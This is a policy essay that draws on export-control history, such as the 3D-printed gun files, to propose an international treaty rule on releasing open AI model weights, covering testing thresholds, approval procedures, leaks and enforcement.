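In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files online for 3D printing the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. According to the company, people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of arms. It complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

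Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the courts refused to let it publish while the case continued. In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to allow publication and pay almost $40,000 towards the company's costs. Washington and several other states sued to block publication. On 31 July, a day before the company's planned relaunch, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, temporarily barred the government from allowing it. He later ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully because it had not given Congress the required notice or adequately explained its decision. The states won on administrative procedure, so the court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

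In 2020, the government moved the files to the Commerce Department's control, under its exception for gun files posted online. Lasnik blocked the move too, but an appeals court overruled him in 2021 because Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions. A treaty partner relying on American export rules would have seen them change twice in three years, and courts intervene each time.

The files remained available throughout. Other groups posted copies within days of Lasnik's first order, and Defense Distributed began selling the designs to Americans by mail, which the export rules did not prevent. Lasnik thought his order still had a point, because posting a file on a prominent website could do harm even if people could already find it in some remote part of the internet. This is reasonable for casual users, but it applies much less to someone who is already looking for the file.

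American law determined what Defense Distributed could put on its website, but the public could get the designs regardless of any country's law. Strict gun laws did not prevent new designs either. In 2020, a pseudonymous designer in Germany and his collaborators released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make without commercially produced gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar later built copies.

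### How model weights differ

The table below compares the controlled items with Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models.

| Item | Approximate size | What a user needs | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code | Kilobytes to megabytes | An ordinary computer | Many programmers |
| H5N1 paper | A few pages | A specialised laboratory and trained virologists | A few research teams |
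| Liberator files | Megabytes | A 3D printer, a nail and ammunition | Many hobbyists |
| Kimi K3 weights | 1.56 terabytes | A large server or rented computing power | A few companies |

K3's size rules out some of the older ways around export controls. At 3,000 bytes a page, its weights would fill about 520 million pages, so nobody could print and scan them as volunteers did with PGP. Size hinders copying the weights over the internet much less, and matters more for running the model.

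The small number of producers is a greater advantage for regulators. A government that stopped one programmer or gun designer from publishing could expect others to release something similar. Few companies can train a model like K3, and they need large data centres, so governments can usually identify them before release. This advantage would shrink if small models became as dangerous as large ones. It is already much weaker for derivative models, which many people can make, just as many hobbyists can alter a gun design.

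Weights can also give a user more direct help than a scientific paper. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that using weapons knowledge depends on organisation and management that are hard to transfer. Someone who runs a model need not reproduce the developer's skill in building it. In a cyberattack, a capable model may do much of the work itself, though this is less true in biology. This is a good reason for a release law to treat dangerous weights more strictly than papers about them, even though Wassenaar's notes exempt both once they are public.

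Each of these governments acted alone. The United States controlled encryption code that other countries allowed, and its order to Defense Distributed did not bind foreign websites. These cases support the weakest-link argument where many people can produce an equivalent, but they are weak evidence about a joint restriction on a few companies. The H5N1 case is the closest to such a restriction, because only a few teams could do the research and the government acted before publication. Officials and experts had time to consider the results because Fouchier had announced them at a conference seven months before the licence decision. The government granted the licence, so the case did not test whether a refusal would have kept the method secret.

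## What draft treaties provide and what a common release rule would need

No group of governments has yet jointly restricted the few companies that could publish a dangerous model. Several researchers have drafted treaties on frontier AI, some with full legal text. These drafts mostly cover how developers train models and include little on publishing the weights. A treaty that allowed frontier training to continue would therefore need a release rule that the drafts don't contain.

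### What the drafts say about weights

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed, with fifteen articles. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. An international technical body could then test the finished model, but only to decide whether to change the training limits. The articles contain no rule on whether the developer may publish the weights.

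This omission may not matter much for new models. The largest training run the draft allows is about a fifth the size of the one that produced gpt-oss-120b, and Scher and colleagues expect models from runs that small to be safe with current algorithms. The omission matters more for models that companies have already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those already public. Others, including some of the best at hacking, are still closed, and no article expressly forbids their owners from publishing them after the agreement takes effect.

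The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. This would stop a developer from turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it would hardly hinder someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge or remove safeguards. Training Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks, would take roughly 2 × 10^20 operations. This is about a five-hundredth of the cap and too little to require a report.

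Limits on hardware would not close the gap either. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and hold 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's original files are too big for a cluster below that limit, but the compressed versions would fit. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from the institute where Scher and colleagues work, says the agreement focuses on hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

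Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be a useful model for a release rule. It forbids countries from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting or publishing it. Scher and colleagues worded it to cover projects spread over several countries, such as one where a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The article applies to research methods, but similar wording could cover a model whose developer, host and modifier are in different countries.

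An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would restrict release without mentioning it. Countries would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 operations. Few public models were that large in 2023. Today the ban on possession would apply to everyone with a copy of gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5, and no government could find them all. The draft also requires emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but its example is withdrawing API access, which would not stop the spread of published weights.

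*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and recommends its own. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit models above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, including from malicious use, the country would have to pause the model's development. The recommendations contain no rule on release, so a developer ordered to pause could still publish the version it already had unless national law forbade it.

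*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines deterrence between the great powers with measures to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. Keeping weights from terrorists implies some limit on publishing dangerous models, but the paper is not a treaty text and does not draft such a limit.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding treaty on AI, does not mention the release of weights. It requires countries to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. Countries can largely decide how to meet these requirements.

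The United States and China could start with something much smaller than any of these treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries develop standards for open-weight models and for testing biological and similar risks. In an early stage of the plan, each country would also notify the other before major deployments above an agreed size. If those deployments included open releases, both governments would have some time to prepare, although neither could stop the other's developers.

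### Which models to cover

A release rule needs an easy way to pick out the models worth testing, and a separate limit that determines which of them developers may publish. Training compute is suitable for picking out models to test, because the developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check the estimate against the chips used. But it is unsuitable as the limit on publication, because weaker models sometimes take more compute to train than stronger ones, as GPT-4 did compared with Kimi K2.5.

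The threshold for testing should therefore be fairly low. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, regulation starts at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^24 would include gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which 10^25 would miss. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10^25. The lower threshold would have meant two or three times as many tests, which seems manageable if most models need only a short one.

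A compute threshold alone would still miss some dangerous models. If a developer distils a large model into a small one, the rule should also count the compute used to train the large model. Specialised biological models also need a lower threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the compute threshold it set for other models.

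The treaty could set the limit on release in an annex listing forbidden capabilities and the test for each, such as completing a particular simulated network attack in more than 10% of attempts. It should specify how many attempts the testers make. If a model fails all of 30 attempts, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 10%. If it fails all of ten attempts, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

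The annex would also have to say who bears the burden of proof, a question on which Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement. The researcher Luca Righetti expects that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them. Miotti and a co-author would make developers provide evidence of safety. Putting the burden on developers suits open-weight release because nobody can reverse it, but American courts might reject this approach. A test with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed pass mark would at least give both kinds of legal system the same result to apply.

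### What counts as release

A workable definition of release is making weights available to anyone the developer has not individually approved. This covers uploads, torrents and shared links, whether or not the recipient pays. The definition should also include partial releases, which a rule that mentioned only complete models would allow. In 2023, the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, and people who had LLaMA could add these to its weights to get Vicuna.

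Leaks are harder to handle. If the law punished only deliberate publication, a developer could leave a server unprotected and call the result an accident. But if it punished every leak equally, a company that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service despite good security would have a reason to hide the theft.

A better rule would require developers to meet a security standard and penalize those that don't, whether or not anyone steals the weights. Developers would also have to report a theft within a day or two, so that hospitals, banks and other likely targets could prepare, and would face a lower penalty if they reported it promptly. Scholefield and colleagues recommend security audits for developers above their threshold, and point out that such audits, already used in other high-risk industries, are better established than tests of AI models.

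The treaty should also set minimum penalties. Scher and colleagues would let each country set its own, as long as they deter violations. Existing laws suggest that countries would interpret that requirement very differently, and a company that had spent millions on training might pay a fine as low as South Korea's rather than comply.

### Notice and testing

The developer would notify its national regulator 60 days before release and give testers access to the weights. The regulator would have 30 days to test the model, the same period as in the American executive order, and other countries would then have 30 days to respond. For comparison, Moonshot published Kimi K3 ten days after announcing it.

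Two months is a substantial delay when open models are about four to seven months behind closed ones. Developers could reduce the delay by giving notice while they finish their own checks, but the rule would still slow legitimate users. An exemption for models that do poorly on a short initial test would spare most of those users the wait.

Every extra copy of the weights could leak, so testers should work on the developer's premises where possible. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for training runs, in which inspectors may examine code and data at the training site but may not take storage devices away.

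National laws must also set the same rule for what happens if a regulator misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would let a slow or hostile agency block a release without giving reasons, while treating it as an approval might lead developers to apply where the regulator has too few staff. In the United States, free-speech law would probably require the government to go to court or let the release proceed. A treaty could reduce the problem and still keep the deadline by letting any other member's institute take over an overdue test.

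### Who approves, and whether others may object

Once one country approves the release of a model's weights, people in every country can get them, so other countries have a strong claim to a say in the decision. The table below compares ways of making that decision, using the earlier example of five countries that each make an independent error in judging a model.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing the harmful model | Chance of blocking the beneficial model |
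|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can approve | 58% | Below 0.1% |
| The developer's country alone | 16% | 16% |
| Two named countries must both approve | 3% | 29% |
| Majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| The developer's country approves, and a majority settles any objection | 2% | 17% |
| All five must approve | Below 0.1% | 58% |

A majority vote does best overall. The second-best option depends on how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken refusal. Because regulators can correct a refusal later, home approval with a right to object looks better than home approval alone. The real figures would be less favourable because the countries would rely on many of the same tests and share some errors.

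The United States and China may refuse to let other countries outvote them on security. Scher and colleagues address this by giving each member of their proposed Executive Council, initially those two countries, a veto over the technical body's decisions. Letting either country veto releases would block many useful models, even if both governments were honest. Each would also have a commercial reason to block the other's best models.

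A right to object could be narrower than a veto. A country would have to show that the model had failed a test on the agreed list, and a general fear of competition would not be grounds for objection. A panel of institutes from several countries would repeat the test and decide by majority within the 30 days. Countries without a frontier developer should have the same right, because their hospitals and power grids are also targets.

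Scholefield and colleagues note that a test requiring deep access or a security clearance may be possible only in the developer's home country. Other countries would then have to accept the results from that country's institute or send cleared observers.

### A tiered version

A rule that allowed only full release or none would forbid some fairly safe uses. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open. If a model above the safety threshold offered a clear scientific benefit, approved researchers could download its weights, much as researchers can apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

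The proposal sets no numerical limits. A treaty could set them as follows, using only test results from copies of the model that testers have trained further and modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

| Test result | Access |
|---|---|
| Below the testing threshold, or weak on the initial test | Publication without further conditions |
| Clearly below the limit on every listed capability | Publication after the 60 days |
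| Too close to the limit to be sure | Sandbox, and access through an API |
| Above the limit | API with monitoring, and a sandbox for vetted researchers |
| Far above the limit | No access outside the developer and government testers |

This version leaves out the downloads for approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues want strict security for them, but the LLaMA leak showed that one careless recipient can make a model public. A sandbox that lets researchers inspect and modify the weights without removing them would serve many of the same purposes. It would cost more, and some researchers would find it slower or be unable to run their own tools.

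Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to help pay for such arrangements. A small company may be unable to, so governments would probably have to subsidise the sandboxes. Özcan and colleagues also suggest that better tracing or watermarking might eventually allow developers to release more capable models. Since current methods are easy to get around, the treaty should let the panel move a model to a more open tier when the evidence improves.

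### Countries that depend on open models

Even a tiered rule would make access to models less secure for countries that cannot train their own frontier models. A government with a copy of the weights can keep using a model whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but a customer with an API account can lose access, as users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

The loss would be smaller than under a general ban, because people could keep the models they already had and developers could still publish models below the limit. But the gap between open models and the best closed ones would probably grow, so a country that relied on open models would fall further behind in the restricted fields, such as finding flaws in its own software.

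One reply is to guarantee access. Under Miotti's draft, countries would cooperate in distributing the benefits of safe AI, but none would have a right to anything specific. A stronger clause would entitle each member to a certain amount of use at a fixed price, from providers in at least two countries, so that no single government could cut off its access. The guarantee should continue during trade disputes and end only if a treaty panel finds a serious violation.

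Some countries would still want the model on their own soil. The developer could install a sealed copy in a secure data centre run by the country, which would protect the country's data and make a sudden cut-off less likely. But the model could leak from any of these sites. If 30 sites each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 26%. Sealed copies therefore seem reasonable for models near the limit, but not for those far above it.

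Guaranteed access gives a government less independence than owning the weights, and some governments will reject it for that reason. The treaty would have to make up for this with other benefits, such as computing power or help defending their networks. Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade to be the most promising incentives for joining a treaty.

### Hosts and modified models

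When a regulator approves a model, it could add the model's digital fingerprint to a shared public list. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the contents of the model's files. Large hosts would have to check new models above a certain size against the list before publishing them. The check takes little effort, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so modified models need another rule.

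Testing every modified model would be impractical because there are so many. But if testers train a model further in the dangerous fields, up to a fixed computing limit, their results give some evidence about copies that other people train within that limit. A limit of 10^22 operations, which Scher and colleagues calculate is about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, would cover most hobbyists and small companies. Developers within the limit would only have to declare which approved model they started from. Larger modifications would need their own tests, as would merged models whose parent models together exceeded the testing threshold.

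This approach makes it unnecessary to ban copies with refusals removed, because the original would have passed the tests without refusals. But if someone finds a better way to train the model for attacks, the earlier tests are no longer very informative. Regulators should be able to order hosts to remove a derivative that exceeds the limit, even though removal would mainly affect casual users.

Someone can upload an unapproved model through BitTorrent without using a hosting platform, so the law should make the upload itself an offence. It should also forbid companies from selling access to the model or building it into products.

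### Can anyone enforce it?

A ban on releasing model weights has to work before publication because, as opponents can reasonably argue, people will share the files anyway, and this is largely true once a model is public. Before publication, the weights are held by a company with staff, customers and a data centre. Preparing a secret release would be risky for a large company, since many employees might know about it and could report it. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper and 168 on the Kimi K2 paper, and their draft protects employees who report violations and offers them asylum.

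Ordinary companies would mostly comply, for the same reasons they comply with other expensive laws. A determined employee with access to the files might still release them, and domestic penalties would not stop a government from publishing a model to harm a rival. The rule can reduce the number of dangerous releases, but a single failure may make a capability permanently public.

Enforcement will also become harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in a month. The rule would then have to cover thousands of possible developers, many unknown to any regulator.

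Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better training methods partly for this reason. Such restrictions would hinder science much more than a release rule would, and would face stronger free-speech objections in the United States. Without them, a release rule for any particular capability is temporary and gives governments a few years to prepare. The objection is therefore much stronger against a rule meant to last indefinitely than against one adopted soon for the most capable models.

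### Models already public

The treaty should leave existing open models alone. Özcan and colleagues do not think their approach requires withdrawing them, since many may count as low-risk, and deleting the dangerous ones from hosts would achieve little. A new version, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need approval even if its predecessor was public.

Choosing the cut-off date is more difficult. If the rule applies only once the treaty is in force, developers will have a reason to publish their best models before then. That could take years: the United States took more than five to pass its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but this duty does not bind the country's companies.

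When they sign, governments could agree to use their existing powers to require developers to give notice and wait 60 days before releasing model weights. China could do this through its export catalogue, and the EU could use its duty to notify. The United States would probably need a new export rule or voluntary commitments, so developers there might be best placed to publish early.

### Releases from outside the treaty

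Members can make a release by an outsider less attractive, but they can't prevent it. Members' hosting sites would refuse the model, their cloud companies would refuse to run it, and their businesses could not sell products based on it. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, an international body would certify countries that meet common standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, which could prevent outsiders from training such a model.

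The same draft permits cyber and military action as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. Force would be a poor response to an open release, because destroying the developer's data centre would not remove copies already downloaded, and the danger from most models would not justify the risk of war.

Once an outsider has published a dangerous model, members must decide whether their own developers may publish equivalents. A continued ban would burden these developers and protect very little. But an automatic exemption would reward a company that arranged for a foreign partner to publish first. The panel should decide each case, and allow only models that are no better than the public one on any listed capability.

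Withdrawal from the treaty creates a similar problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters, but the country could still publish any weights it had when it left. The release rule should therefore continue to apply to models trained before withdrawal, though the remaining members could enforce it only through trade measures and similar pressure.

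### Revising the thresholds

If the estimated threefold yearly fall is right, a testing threshold of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two to keep covering models of the same capability. The annual reviews in Miotti's draft would probably be frequent enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who suggest reviewing compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

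The list of forbidden capabilities may need to change faster. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A release rule could use the same procedure to suspend approvals in response to a newly discovered kind of attack. The rule should also allow limits to be raised, because there is less reason to keep a model closed once software companies have repaired the flaws it can exploit.

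Changes made by an international body do not automatically become national law. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions made after ratification by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not binding law in American courts. The implementing statute should therefore require a national agency to adopt each change within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and to explain publicly if it does not. A country that adopted a change late would still allow releases that other countries had already restricted.

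### One model in three countries

A hypothetical model has 2.2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them at a time, and took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. A Chinese company develops it, an American host distributes it, and a French company trains it further on 300 million tokens and publishes the result.

Under China's draft rules, the model is below the compute trigger of 10^26 operations but above the limit of two trillion parameters. The developer would probably need an export licence, which it would normally get automatically.

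American law would add very little. The host has no duty to check the model, export controls do not apply to published weights, and California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's requirements are stricter because training the model took well over 10^25 operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but would not have to wait for approval. The French company's training takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/100,000 of the amount that would make it a provider under the Commission's one-third test.

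If the developer were American and the host Chinese, only the EU would require tests before release. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid the original training run, which is 60 times the draft's limit. But if the training had happened before the agreement, the draft would allow both the publication and the French modification.

Under the common rule, the Chinese developer gives 60 days' notice. Testers remove the model's refusals and train it further, using up to 10^22 operations. Suppose the model then completes the listed network attack in 9 of 30 attempts. Its true success rate is probably between 15% and 49%, above the 10% limit. The Chinese regulator refuses permission, and the American host finds no approved fingerprint and rejects the files. The French company can still fine-tune the model through the developer's API, where the developer can inspect the training data.

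If the model fails all 30 attempts and stays below the other limits, the regulator approves it and sends the results to the other members. If the American institute succeeds with the attack during the second month, the panel repeats the test. Otherwise the fingerprint goes on the list, the host publishes the model, and the French company may publish its version after declaring the original.

If China has not joined, the American host still rejects the model, but the developer can upload it to ModelScope. The French company can no longer sell products based on it or lawfully publish its own version. But anyone in France, the United States or elsewhere who wants the model for an attack can download it the same day.
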